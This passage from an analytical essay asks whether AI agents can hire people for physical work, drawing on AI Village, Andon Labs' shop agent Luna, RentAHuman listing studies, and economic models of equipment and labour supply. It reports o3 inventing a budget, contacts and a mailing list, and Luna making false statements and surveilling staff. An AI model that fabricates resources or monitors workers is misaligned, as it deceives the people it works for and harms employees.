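People sometimes do what an AI system asks without being paid. In AI Village, a public project by AI Digest, several AI agents share a chat room and work towards a common goal. In May 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* reports that 23 people attended the event in San Francisco on 18 June. The agents had written the story, promoted the event, recruited a human master of ceremonies, and made slides, a website and a sign-up form.

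AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reports that about 25 people attended and that the work took 33 days. The agents spent much of that time looking for a venue. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agent responsible, OpenAI's o3, invented a budget, a phone and a contact list, and the other agents believed these were real. By day 20 the organisers had told the agents to give up on venues and pick a park, and o3 promptly chose Dolores Park. It later invented a mailing list of 93 people.

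The agents therefore succeeded only after humans had removed the one part of the plan that required a deal with a business. Attending a free event in a park also takes little effort, and some guests presumably came because AI agents were the hosts. Regular work can't depend on that kind of curiosity. In 2026, AI Digest recorded more than 50 sign-ups for a later event, but signing up takes even less effort than attending.

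### Shops with employees

In 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop, Andon Market, sells games, tote bags and household goods. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also posted job listings, held interviews and hired people.

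By June the shop had two full-time workers, Fortune (2026) reports. Andon Labs also has a café, where the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, all without human help. These are the clearest cases so far of AI systems doing a recruiter's whole job. Luna may also have decided on its own to recruit. In a blog post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company says Luna advertised because it knew that it needed staff. If so, this differs from the TaskRabbit test, in which the researchers told the model to hire someone.

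But Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's two workers, and it guarantees their pay and legal protection. This limits what the experiment can show about the labour market, because in a large city a properly paid job with a real company will attract applicants whether a person or a program writes the advertisement. The shop tests how well an AI system can recruit when it has a company behind it. It is still unknown whether anyone would take a permanent job with an agent that had only a bank balance.

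Luna's record as a manager is mixed. KTVU mentions problems with staff schedules and large unnecessary orders, and the founders doubted Luna's forecast that the shop would turn a profit within three months. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an OECD entry, adds that Luna made false statements about the shop, surveilled its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. An AI system wrote the entry, which doesn't represent the OECD's official view, so it is weak evidence for the details. If the Afghanistan report is right, Luna could find a willing candidate without noticing that the person lived too far away to work in a California shop.

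### A marketplace for agents

In each of these cases, a company or research group had set up the relationship in advance. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, should be a better test, since any agent with money can use it. People create profiles with their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can search the profiles and book someone directly, or post a job and wait for applications. It can do this through MCP, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, or an ordinary programming interface. Human customers can use the website. According to RentAHuman, the customer sets the task and the proof required, and the site holds the payment in escrow until the customer reviews the evidence and approves the work.

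The site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening and more than 787,000 profiles by December 2026, with over 100 countries listed on them. Creating a profile takes far less effort than doing a job, and many people may have signed up out of curiosity after the launch received a lot of press coverage, then never returned. The total also matters little for a task such as moving a parcel across Leeds, because only people in Leeds who still check the site can help.

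Demand was much smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February, about two weeks after the site opened. A listing can ask for many workers, and these offered 12,049 places in total, an average of 40 each. Some wanted as many as 500 people to perform the same small action on social media. RentAHuman's home page advertised "12,049 total bounties" on the same day, so the site apparently counted each place as a separate job.

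The median pay was $25 per worker. Excluding two joke listings at around $1 million, offers ranged from $1 to $1,000, and 37.5 per cent were below $10. People could do the work remotely in 91.7 per cent of listings.

Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 listings, or 32.7 per cent, came through programmatic channels, meaning MCP or the programming interface. They call this a lower bound on automated posting, because software can also use the website as a person would. But the figure could also overstate how often AI agents hire people, since a person can write a short script that posts jobs. One account posted 20 listings under three names, including "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds between listings. Software almost certainly posted them, but we don't know who decided that the work needed doing. The programmatic share fell to 24.3 per cent after the first few days, so some of the early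 activity was probably experimentation.

A few listings read as though an agent wrote them. An account called Clawdia asked for someone to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19.30, holding a cold soft drink. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell. That listing included detailed measurements and the explanation "I need a body", and it received 31 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar don't report whether anybody brought the drink or designed the shell.

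They also judged that some listings sought help with some form of abuse, which they defined broadly enough to include the soft drink. Their table of categories gives 35 such listings and their table of screening rules gives 51, so the share is between 12 and 17 per cent.

### How many jobs anyone did

Whether these listings led to work is harder to establish, because the paper's figures conflict. It sorts the 303 listings into five statuses:

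| Status on 20 February 2026 | Sign that the customer had chosen a worker? | Listings (share) |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | Yes | 39 (12.9%) |
| Completed | Yes | 37 (12.2%) |
| Partly filled | Yes, for some places | 9 (3%) |
| Still open | No | 168 (55.4%) |
| Cancelled | No | 50 (16.5%) |

Customers had filled very few of the places they advertised. Only 85 listings, or 28 per cent, have a status which suggests that the customer had chosen anyone. Yet the paper's text gives the number of filled or partly filled listings as 295 out of 303, or 97.4 per cent, which contradicts its reference to low fill rates a few lines later. The 295 is probably the number of filled places, not listings, because the paper attributes 194 of them to just nine listings. The fill rate would then be 295 out of 12,049 places, or 2.4 per cent. A separate table in the paper gives an even lower rate of 0.8 per cent,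 and the text does not explain the difference.

Most of the filled places were not physical jobs either. The nine listings that account for 194 of them were mainly social-media campaigns.

The "completed" label is also unreliable. Of the 37 completed listings, 35 show no filled place, so a customer can evidently mark a job as complete without formally hiring anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some customers let applicants do the work as part of their application and then never pay. To test this, one of them applied for a small online task, did it and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work. A single trial can't show how common the practice is, and some of the 35 may reflect poor record-keeping or payments made elsewhere. Even so, the 12.2 per cent completion rate doesn't reliably measure the share of listings for which a worker did the job and was paid.

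The paper's text reports 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing, but its table by channel adds up to 29,953. The table's percentages fit the smaller number, so the larger one may be a misprint. There were 4.2 applications per place by the larger count and 2.5 by the smaller, or between about 100 and 170 for every place filled. A worker who sent out 100 applications could expect one job at best, and probably a badly paid one. Applying may take only a few seconds, but people are unlikely to keep doing it for long at those odds.

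### Three months later

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) has a larger sample of 981 listings, collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. About a fifth were advertisements, offers of services or posts that asked nobody to do anything, which left 779 requests for work. The sample is not random and some searches of the site failed, so the totals are only a rough guide to the site's size.

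YeckehZaare's human coders read each of the 779 listings and found that 378, or 48.5 per cent, required the worker to do something in the physical world. The February study measured something different. It used a field that customers fill in, and found that over 90 per cent of listings allowed remote work. A job can have no fixed location and still require somebody to go out and take a photograph. The mix of jobs may also have changed between the two studies.

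Customers had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings, just over half. The data do not show why, but some customers may have lost interest and others may have found a worker elsewhere. The number of listings that showed any applications was also 404, though these were not necessarily the same listings. The median listing in February had 29 applications, so if the counts are comparable, workers had become less eager.

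Agents appear to have been a small minority of the customers. The site labelled 676 of the 779 listings as coming from humans, 72 as coming from agents or bots (including the one from a rival site) and 31 as "other". The 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Of those 72 listings, 54 (75 per cent) required physical action, compared with 44.7 per cent of those labelled human. One would expect this difference if agents mainly hire people for things that software can't do, but YeckehZaare treats that only as a hypothesis, because the 72 listings came from so few customers and the difference depends heavily on the mix of job categories.

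The labels are doubtful, because in February the site had marked 300 of 303 listings as human, including every one that came through a programmatic channel. An agent can easily pass as a person in these records, so the 72 may be an undercount. But the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings, and he has no obvious reason to play down the role of AI.

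Pérez Colomé also describes two jobs that people completed. In Budapest, somebody earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The customer was a human artist who wanted to try out the site. In Porto, somebody earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing didn't include a reason. Liteplo says such jobs are simple because the site is concentrating on tasks anyone can do, but he says customers also post skilled work such as photography and security audits.

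Rival sites had almost no business. In May, YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

### Many sellers and few buyers

The first premise of the hiring argument requires both speed and a known price. The TaskRabbit run is still the best evidence for speed, even though it is more than three years old and the job was clerical. It took place on an ordinary gig platform, where workers expect to get paid and customers expect to hire. RentAHuman has far more profiles than work, but after people apply, the customer must still choose someone, and that person must then do the job.

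The low fill rate is not strong evidence against the premise. An agent that really wants to hire should do well in a market with many applicants and few customers, because it has little competition. If it offered $70 for a two-hour errand in a large city, it would probably find somebody, as the artist in Budapest did. The low fill rate may mostly reflect customers who were joking, experimenting or never intended to pay. Serious customers offering good money and finding nobody would be much stronger evidence against the premise, but neither study reports that.

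But the same figures do not strongly support the premise either, because they come from a market that serious customers have hardly used. Nobody knows what would happen if a few thousand agents began posting local jobs every day. Workers who have applied a hundred times without success may have left by the time real customers arrive. The lack of working rivals is another weakness, because an agent that lost access to RentAHuman would have to go back to platforms designed for people, such as TaskRabbit, where researchers had to supply the account and the name for the test.

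It is also unclear why there are so few buyers. Agents may rarely have money of their own, or their owners may not let them spend it, as Anthropic did not let Claudius. Agents may also seldom need a stranger to do something physical for them, or their owners may find it easier to book a courier themselves. Demand could grow quickly if permission is the obstacle and owners relax their rules, but it may stay small if agents have little use for errands, however many profiles the site has.

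A customer knows the price beforehand only in a limited sense. On RentAHuman, 86.5 per cent of the February listings offered a fixed sum, so a customer who pays through the site knows what an approved job will cost, but not how many attempts it will take to get a finished job or how long they will last. Neither study followed listings through to paid work, and an agent without a body has to judge each result from photographs and messages, which gets harder when several jobs depend on one another. For a single errand, the agent can post the job again. This takes time but little money, so the premise looks fairly safe for small jobs without a tight deadline. For anything urgent, an agent would do better to hire through an established platform or a firm that sends a replacement if the first worker doesn't turn up.

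## When hiring needs no new factory, and when it does

The RentAHuman account that offered $90 for the design of a robot shell would next have needed someone to make the shell. That takes at least a 3D printer, or a workshop with metal cutters and presses if the shell has to bear weight. The second premise of the hiring argument is that such equipment already exists and the hired people or firms can use it. This is true of much ordinary work, because the people who do the work own the equipment.

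### Renting the van along with the driver

A plumber arrives with a van, pipe cutters and a stock of fittings. A courier brings a vehicle, and a machine shop has milling machines, a floor that can carry them and a power supply large enough to run them. The customer pays one price, which includes a charge for using all this. The charge stays low because many customers share the equipment. If a plumber buys a $2,000 tool and uses it on 200 jobs, each customer pays about $10 for it.

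Hiring people who bring their own tools suits an agent without a body, which has nowhere to store tools and nobody to maintain them. The agent doesn't even have to know which tools the job requires. When it hires individuals away from their employers, though, most of the equipment stays behind. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, which is about $424,000 per worker. Such totals normally include buildings and infrastructure as well as machines, so the tools a typical worker handles are worth far less. Still, if the agent with $1 million hired 500 average workers for a week and put them in an empty field, they would leave behind about $212 million of capital.

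### How much equipment stands idle

An agent can rent time on a machine only if the owner has some to spare. The usual measure of spare capacity is capacity utilisation, which is actual output as a percentage of what existing plants could sustain on a realistic schedule with normal maintenance breaks. US manufacturers ran at 75.9 per cent of capacity in September 2026, against an average of 78.2 per cent since 1972, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). The October figure was 76 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Industrial Production Declines 0.4 Percent Amid Utilities Downturn* (2026).

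Europe has similar slack. The European Commission's *Business and consumer survey results for July 2026* (2026) put EU industry at 77.9 per cent of capacity, below the long-term average of 80.4 per cent that the Commission gave in April. In Belgium the rate fell to 73 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since April 2020, and in Wallonia, in the south of the country, it was 67.1 per cent.

Anews' *Belgian industry operating at lowest capacity level since COVID-19 crisis* (2026) describes this as nearly three in ten machines standing idle. The number doesn't show that, since a factory can also run every machine for fewer hours. A buyer also couldn't fill the whole gap. In the boom of 1988–89, US manufacturing peaked at 85.5 per cent of capacity. Going from 76 per cent to that level would raise output by 12.5 per cent, which is a better estimate of the room available than the 24 per cent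 nominally unused.

Most of the European slack seems to come from a lack of customers. In the Commission's July survey, 33.9 per cent of industrial managers said that weak demand limited their production, 17.1 per cent mentioned a labour shortage and 12.6 per cent a shortage of materials or equipment. Many manufacturers would therefore welcome an agent with money and a clear order. Service firms had much less spare capacity, as they were already operating at 90.5 per cent.

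The amount of slack also depends on the industry. These are the Federal Reserve's figures for the United States:

| Industry | Utilisation, June 2026 | Average, 1972–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles and parts | 69.6% | 74.4% |
| Semiconductors and related components | 72.2% | 79.1% |
| Plastics and rubber products | 75.1% | 81.6% |
| Fabricated metal products | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| Machinery | 81.5% | 78.2% |
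| Electrical equipment, appliances and components | 85.8% | 81.7% |

An agent that wanted brackets or plastic housings could probably find a factory to make them. But the semiconductor figure covers many kinds of component made in the United States, while most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so it does not mean that more than a quarter of the capacity for AI chips is free. Similarly, the electrical equipment industry as a whole had 14 per cent of its capacity unused, but buyers of large transformers were waiting more than two years.

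### Buying the finished thing

The easiest way to use somebody else's factory is to order from it. Contract manufacturers make goods to other companies' designs. Foxconn, for example, assembles iPhones for Apple, and thousands of smaller firms make circuit boards, machined parts or plastic mouldings. For simple parts, many of these firms quote a price from an uploaded design file and deliver within days or a few weeks. Contract research laboratories similarly synthesise compounds, test samples and run studies for customers who may never visit.

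For an agent, such an order consists of a file, a payment and a delivery address. But the agent still has to get the specification right, because even a good machine shop will make a useless part if the drawing is wrong. The agent also needs somebody to check what arrives, which can be another laboratory or a hired inspector.

Some orders require new equipment even at an existing factory. A moulded plastic part needs its own steel mould, which commonly costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars and takes several weeks to make. The cost per part is small in an order of 50,000 but high for a single robot shell, which the agent would do better to have 3D-printed.

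Ordering finished work instead of hiring people does not remove the equipment limit either. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, is a contract manufacturer too. Nvidia has no chip plants of its own, and any company with a chip design can ask TSMC to produce it. But when the production lines are full, a new customer has to wait or take the place of an existing one.

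### How far extra workers stretch the same machines

Suppose an agent has hired everybody who comes with spare equipment and keeps hiring. Economists describe what happens next with a production function, a formula for the output that a given amount of labour and equipment can produce.

In this example, a group of workshops produces output Y with equipment K and labour L. All three equal 1 at the start, so L = 2 means twice as many workers of the same skill. Wages make up 60 per cent of the value the workshops produce, and the owners of the equipment get the other 40 per cent. K stays at 1 because the agent can hire people this month but can't add machines.

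The best-known formula is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6

Doubling the labour multiplies output by 2^0.6 = 1.52, and ten times the labour multiplies it by 10^0.6 = 3.98. Every further 1 per cent of labour adds about 0.6 per cent to output, however many people already work there, so output has no ceiling. A million times as many workers would produce about 4,000 times as much with the same machines, which is implausible for a real workshop.

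The formula gives this result because it assumes that firms can replace equipment with labour fairly easily. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do it. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 5 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. In the Cobb-Douglas function it is always 1. A more general formula allows any constant value, written here as s:

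Y = (0.4 × K^r + 0.6 × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

If s is 0.5, r is −1, and the formula becomes:

Y = 1/(0.4/K + 0.6/L)

Doubling labour now gives an output of 1/(0.4 + 0.3) = 1.43, and ten times the labour gives 1/(0.4 + 0.06) = 2.17. As the agent hires more people, 0.6/L shrinks towards zero but 0.4/K does not change, so output approaches 1/0.4 = 2.5 and never exceeds it.

The two formulas differ in what they assume an extra worker can do once others are using all the machines. On a building site with one excavator, newcomers can dig with spades. The Cobb-Douglas function in effect assumes that there is always some such way to be useful, while an elasticity of 0.5 implies that these ways run out. After labour has grown tenfold, an extra worker under Cobb-Douglas adds about 40 per cent of what one added at the start. With an elasticity of 0.5, the figure is less than 5 per cent. The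 choice of formula hardly matters for small amounts of hiring. With 10 per cent more labour, output rises by 5.9 per cent under Cobb-Douglas and 5.8 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5.

### What the estimates say

In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of this elasticity from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value, but they attribute that high figure to three problems. One is publication bias, which means some results are more easily published than others. Another is that some studies rely on comparisons between countries, which differ in many ways besides wages and equipment. Many studies also leave out the equation for how much capital firms choose to use. Without these problems, the average falls to 0.3.

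The next table applies the formula to several values. It keeps equipment fixed and labour's share at 60 per cent.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with twice the labour | Output with ten times the labour | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.52 | 3.98 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 1.51 | 3.71 | About 3,800 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

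If the elasticity is about 0.3, a tenfold increase in workers raises output by less than half. The ceiling on output also depends on labour's share. Erdil and Besiroglu use a share of 0.7, which would raise the ceiling from 2.5 to 3.33 times the original output at an elasticity of 0.5. Their own model is Cobb-Douglas, so it has no ceiling, but this matters less because they also let equipment grow.

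None of these numbers is a forecast for a particular workshop. The estimates mostly come from firms, industries and countries where the ratio of workers to equipment changed modestly, so a tenfold increase is far outside the evidence. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) objects to the whole approach because it adds barristers and bricklayers together as "labor" and bulldozers and bridges as "capital". This is a good objection, since a building site short of bricklayers or bulldozers can't use barristers or bridges instead.

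The formula also counts machines rather than the hours they run, so it can underestimate how much output hiring adds. A workshop that opens for 40 hours a week uses its machines for less than a quarter of the 168 hours available. If it triples its staff and runs three shifts, it might nearly triple its output, whereas the formula with an elasticity of 0.5 gives only 1.67 times the original output. Night work costs more and machines wear out sooner, but a buyer in a hurry may accept that. Chip plants already run day and night, so they can't add shifts.

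### From carrying boxes to making chips

How much an agent gains from hiring more people therefore depends on the task. The values in this table are rough orders of magnitude, meant only to show how widely tasks differ.

| Work | Equipment per worker | Likely effect of ten times the workers |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying and delivering on foot | Under $1,000 | Close to ten times the work |
| Inspecting and photographing | About $1,000, mostly a phone | Close to ten times the work |
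| Simple assembly by hand | A few thousand dollars | Close to ten times, given parts and floor space |
| Plumbing and electrical repair | Tens of thousands of dollars | A large gain until vans and tools run out |
| Construction with cranes and excavators | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Faster finishing work, little extra lifting |
| Machining metal | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Up to three or four times, through extra shifts |
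| Making advanced chips | Several million dollars | Almost none |
| Generating power at a large gas plant | Tens of millions of dollars | Almost none |

Labour can be a poor substitute for equipment, as it is in power generation. A reasonably fit person on a bicycle generator can sustain about 100 watts, while an H100 chip can draw 700. Running one chip would therefore take seven people pedalling at once, not counting cooling. At $50 an hour each, they would cost $350 an hour, while renting the chip with electricity included costs about $4 an hour.

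In published cases of AI systems hiring people, most of the jobs are near the top of the table. The restocking in Project Vend, the sign in Budapest and the walk in Porto needed almost no equipment. These cases are good evidence that an agent can buy this kind of work, but they provide very little evidence about the jobs in the lower rows.

### Paying people to build the equipment

An agent that runs out of machines could pay people to make more. This works given enough time. In both formulas, if equipment and labour both grow tenfold, output does too, whatever the elasticity. So the dispute is mainly about how long it takes to make the equipment.

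Binder's analysis gives some idea of how fast physical output could grow, although it concerns an economy in which robots run by AI have replaced human workers. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on each industry's machines and buildings. He calculates that such an economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years when construction delays are included.

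Getting to that point is much slower. In Binder's model of the build-out, which starts from today's economy, total production takes several years to double and electricity generation takes about four. The machine tools needed to make robots are in short supply, and investors bid against everybody else for machinery and builders. Idle factories increase production because making physical goods suddenly becomes more profitable.

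These estimates favour the hiring argument because Binder assumes that AI can do all human work and that a large part of the economy's output goes into new equipment. An agent that hires people has neither advantage. If equipment still takes years to build when labour is no longer scarce, hiring more people cannot cut that to months. However, Binder is modelling a whole economy, and one rich buyer that wants one factory could get it sooner by outbidding others.

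Erdil and Besiroglu write that land, energy and capital may be hard to accumulate quickly, but in their model, investment delays of a few years reduce the eventual growth rate only slightly. Equipment can still limit hiring in the short run, because an economy can grow very fast over twenty years even if nobody can get a new turbine in the first two.

A project takes as long as its slowest part. If a factory needs a year of building work and a transformer that takes two and a half years to arrive, twice as many builders might finish the walls in eight months, but the factory would still have to wait for the transformer. Builders can dig foundations and pour concrete with equipment that is fairly easy to rent, but they cannot make a turbine blade without machine tools, which cut and shape metal. Making more machine tools takes other machine tools, along with precision bearings and control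 electronics. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips.

In 1958 the Chinese government put tens of millions of people to work making iron and steel, many of them in small home-built furnaces, and much of the metal was unusable. The United States did far better with aircraft in the Second World War, raising annual production from about 6,000 in 1940 to more than 95,000 in 1944. But that took four years, even though the country already had a large car industry whose plants it could convert and a government that could tell manufacturers what to make.

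US manufacturing capacity grew by only 1 per cent in the year to September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve. It could grow faster, since manufacturers with idle machines have little reason to expand. But demand for some equipment is already strong. RTTNews' *U.S. Industrial Production Unexpectedly Drops 0.4% In October* (2026) quotes Bernard Yaros of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, who says that many sectors tied to AI construction and defence spending were still expanding. An agent that wanted the same machinery would be bidding against some of the richest buyers in the world.

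### Projects too small to meet the limit

The fixed total of equipment doesn't seem to matter to an agent with limited aims. If it wants a parcel moved, a roof repaired or fifty brackets made, it needs only a tiny share of the equipment around it. This is probably true of nearly everything people would ask an agent to do for them. It is also true of some very ambitious plans, such as the one Yudkowsky describes, which needs only one hired stranger and a few laboratories.

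How large a project can be before existing capacity limits it depends on which machines it needs and how many are free. Suppose a town's workshops have 100 machining centres running at 77 per cent of capacity, now typical of US metalworking. If they could go up to 83 per cent, the level of the mid-1990s boom, the town would have spare time equal to about six machines. At $100 an hour and 160 hours a month for each machine, that time is worth $96,000 a month. A larger order would have to go partly to other towns, wait for extra shifts or push out existing customers.

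An agent that can order from anywhere has many such towns to choose from. As a rough judgement, a project of a few million dollars that uses common trades and workshops should rarely run into the limit. One that spends hundreds of millions in a year on a single kind of work probably will, and one that spends billions almost certainly will. But the budget matters less than the scarcest thing the project needs. An agent building its own data centre could reach the limit when it orders its first large transformer, before it has hired more than a handful of people.

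## How many people can be hired, and how fast

The third premise of the hiring argument is that labour and equipment remain easy to get when an agent hires on a large scale. Extra workers add little once all the equipment is in use, but carrying parcels, photographing buildings and knocking on doors require very little equipment. For work like this, the main limits are how many people will take the job and how much pay they want.

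### The size of the pool

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, expects about 186 million people to be unemployed in 2026, or 4.9 per cent of the labour force, according to UN News (2026). That implies a labour force of 3.8 billion, of whom 3.6 billion have work. The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) forecast that employment would grow by 1.5 per cent, or 53 million, in 2025, which implies a similar total of about 3.5 billion people in work beforehand.

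More people might take a job than are counted as unemployed. Altiorem's *World of work series*, a summary of the ILO's 2026 report, gives a wider "jobs gap" of 408 million, which includes people who want paid work but are not actively looking for it. People with jobs can also switch or take extra work at weekends. Nearly 300 million workers earn less than $3 a day, so an agent paying $5 an hour would offer them more for an hour than they now earn in a day. But many of them live far from the ports, factories and data centres where an agent might need work done.

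Workers received 52.3 per cent of world income in 2024, according to Dawn's *Labour income falls amid rising inequality* (2024). The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2024) equates 1.6 percentage points of that share with $2.4 trillion a year, which puts the world's total pay at roughly $78 trillion, adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates the total would be nearer $57 trillion, and an agent that spent $1 billion a year on labour would add less than 0.002 per cent to it.

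No buyer can hire from all of this at once, though, and the groups that are easiest to reach are much smaller. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people did online gig work. The range is wide because many of them do it only occasionally. The work is done on a computer, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many people would do physical work. Staffing firms also place people in physical jobs. The World Employment Confederation, their international trade body, has estimated that they place around 60 million people a year. In the United States they employ more than 10 million temporary workers over a year but only a little over two million in an average week, and those two million already have assignments.

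The number of people who can be hired quickly depends heavily on location. US employers make about five million hires a month, so an agent that wanted 5,000 people within a month would need one in a thousand of those hires. If it wanted them all in one metropolitan area of a million people, where employers make perhaps 15,000 hires a month, it would need a third of the area's hires.

### What it costs to double a workforce

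The elasticity of labour supply measures how strongly the amount of labour on offer responds to pay. The response is usually weaker for a whole market than for one employer. A café that pays more than its neighbours can hire their staff, but if every café in the city raises pay, the extra workers have to come from other kinds of work, other places, or people without jobs.

If the elasticity is constant, an employer that wants more workers has to multiply pay by:

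(new workforce / old workforce)^(1/elasticity)

With an elasticity of 4, doubling the workforce means raising pay by 19 per cent (2^(1/4) = 1.19). The wage bill then grows to 2 × 1.19, or about 2.4 times what it was, because existing workers get the rise too. If the employer could keep them on the old rate, the bill would be 2.19 times what it was, at least until they learned what the new hires earn. Keeping them on the old rate may be easier for an agent that makes each worker a private offer.

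The next table applies the formula to other elasticities, assuming that everyone gets the new rate.

| Elasticity | Pay for twice the workforce | Wage bill for twice the workforce | Pay for ten times the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 8 times | 100 times |
| 1.7 | 1.5 times | 3 times | 3.9 times |
| 4 | 1.19 times | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 7 | 1.1 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
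| 23 | 1.03 times | 2.06 times | 1.1 times |

An agent with no staff has no workforce of its own to put into the formula, so a better starting point is the number of people who already do the work nearby. As an invented example, suppose a city has 5,000 couriers, the elasticity is 4 and the agent wants 500 more. Couriers' pay has to rise by 2.4 per cent. If the agent instead wants 500 more electricians, the city has 2,000, and the elasticity over a few months is only 0.5, electricians' pay has to rise by 56 per cent, and every builder in the city has to match it or lose staff. The cost of adding the same number of people can therefore differ greatly between occupations.

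### Estimates for a single employer

Sokolova and Sorensen (2020), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, collected 1,320 estimates of the labor supply elasticity that individual employers face, from 53 studies. They left out estimates for whole markets. Most of the studies measure how pay affects how often people quit. Researchers then double that effect, assuming that higher pay attracts recruits as strongly as it retains staff.

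The median estimate is 1.68. The average is 10.6, but a few implausibly large values pull it up, including one of 999.9 with a standard error of 6,666.6. Sokolova and Sorensen also found that researchers tend not to report negative estimates, which would mean that higher pay drives workers away, so the published estimates are too high on average.

They then calculated what a well-designed study would find, and got figures between 5.7 and 7.2. These figures are very uncertain. For the estimate of 7.1, the ordinary 95 per cent interval is 1.75 to 12.5, and a more cautious method gives an interval that includes zero. The figures also assume publication in a leading journal. Elasticities published in such journals are about 3.6 higher, other things being equal, so without that assumption the 7.1 would fall by about half. It is odd for an estimate of how workers behave to depend so much on where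 it is published, though leading journals may well publish more careful work.

Another method estimates how much more employers have to pay when they have more workers. Adjusted in the same way, it gives an elasticity of about 23. Sokolova and Sorensen suggest that the methods may measure different things, since quitting reflects an employer's hold over its existing workers, while this method may better reflect its position with recruits. An agent would mostly be hiring new people, so the higher figure may apply better to it. If so, doubling a workforce would raise pay by only 3 per cent.

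For an ordinary employer, a labour supply elasticity anywhere from 2 to 20 seems reasonable. Doubling the workforce would then mean raising pay by 4 to 41 per cent, which a rich buyer could afford. Expanding is harder for an employer that already hires a large part of the local workforce, because it has fewer rivals to take people from.

### A task site where pay hardly matters

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, customers post small computer tasks for anyone registered on the site. Some take less than a minute and pay as little as one cent, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. One would expect workers to go wherever the pay is best, since they can change customers with a click.

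Dube, Jacobs and colleagues found in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018) that offering more pay attracts online workers only slightly faster. They recorded how long more than 600,000 batches of tasks stayed on a site before workers had taken them all. Difficult tasks may pay more and still fill slowly, so simply comparing pay with waiting time would be misleading. They therefore trained a program to predict both from the description, the size of the batch and other details, and checked whether batches that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted. The elasticity was about 0.08, so doubling the pay would shorten the wait by around 6 per cent.

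They also reanalysed five experiments that randomised pay. In three, different workers saw different offers for the same task, and the elasticity was between 0.05 and 0.11. In the other two, people who had already done a task could do more for a bonus, and the elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.5.

The pay formula is unreliable for pay differences much larger than those in the data. With an elasticity of 0.1, it implies that a customer would have to multiply pay by 2^10, or 1,024, to double the number of workers, so a ten-cent task would cost $102. Workers can be plentiful even when the elasticity is low. If 1,000 people will do a task for 10 cents and 1,010 will do it for 11, the elasticity is only about 0.1.

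### Drivers who arrive within weeks

*Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) found a very different result for Uber's fares. It covered 36 US cities between June 2014 and January 2017, when Uber changed its basic fares in different cities at different times. Hall and Knoepfle worked for Uber, and Horton's spouse had worked there, but the company did not review the paper before publication.

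When fares go up, drivers earn more per hour at first. Existing drivers then work longer and new ones join. Passengers take fewer rides at the higher price, so drivers spend more time waiting. After about eight weeks, hourly earnings are roughly back to their original level.

A 10 per cent rise in the basic fare leaves drivers' hourly earnings almost unchanged. It reduces the share of working time that drivers spend with passengers by about 7 per cent, and the average surge multiplier, the extra charge at busy times, by about 2 per cent. Combined with the higher fare, these reductions would multiply hourly earnings by 1.10 × 0.93 × 0.98, which is almost exactly 1. Hall and colleagues estimate that hourly earnings end up 0.7 per cent higher, but they can't rule out no change.

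An earlier version of the study, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle's *Labor Market Equilibration*, calls the supply of drivers "highly elastic", most likely because drivers choose their own hours and new ones can join easily. If an agent ordered thousands of extra rides, drivers should spend less time waiting and earn more per hour, which should attract more of them. However, the study examined changes in fares rather than a surge in orders, and a higher fare reduced the number of completed trips.

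### Why the estimates can all be right

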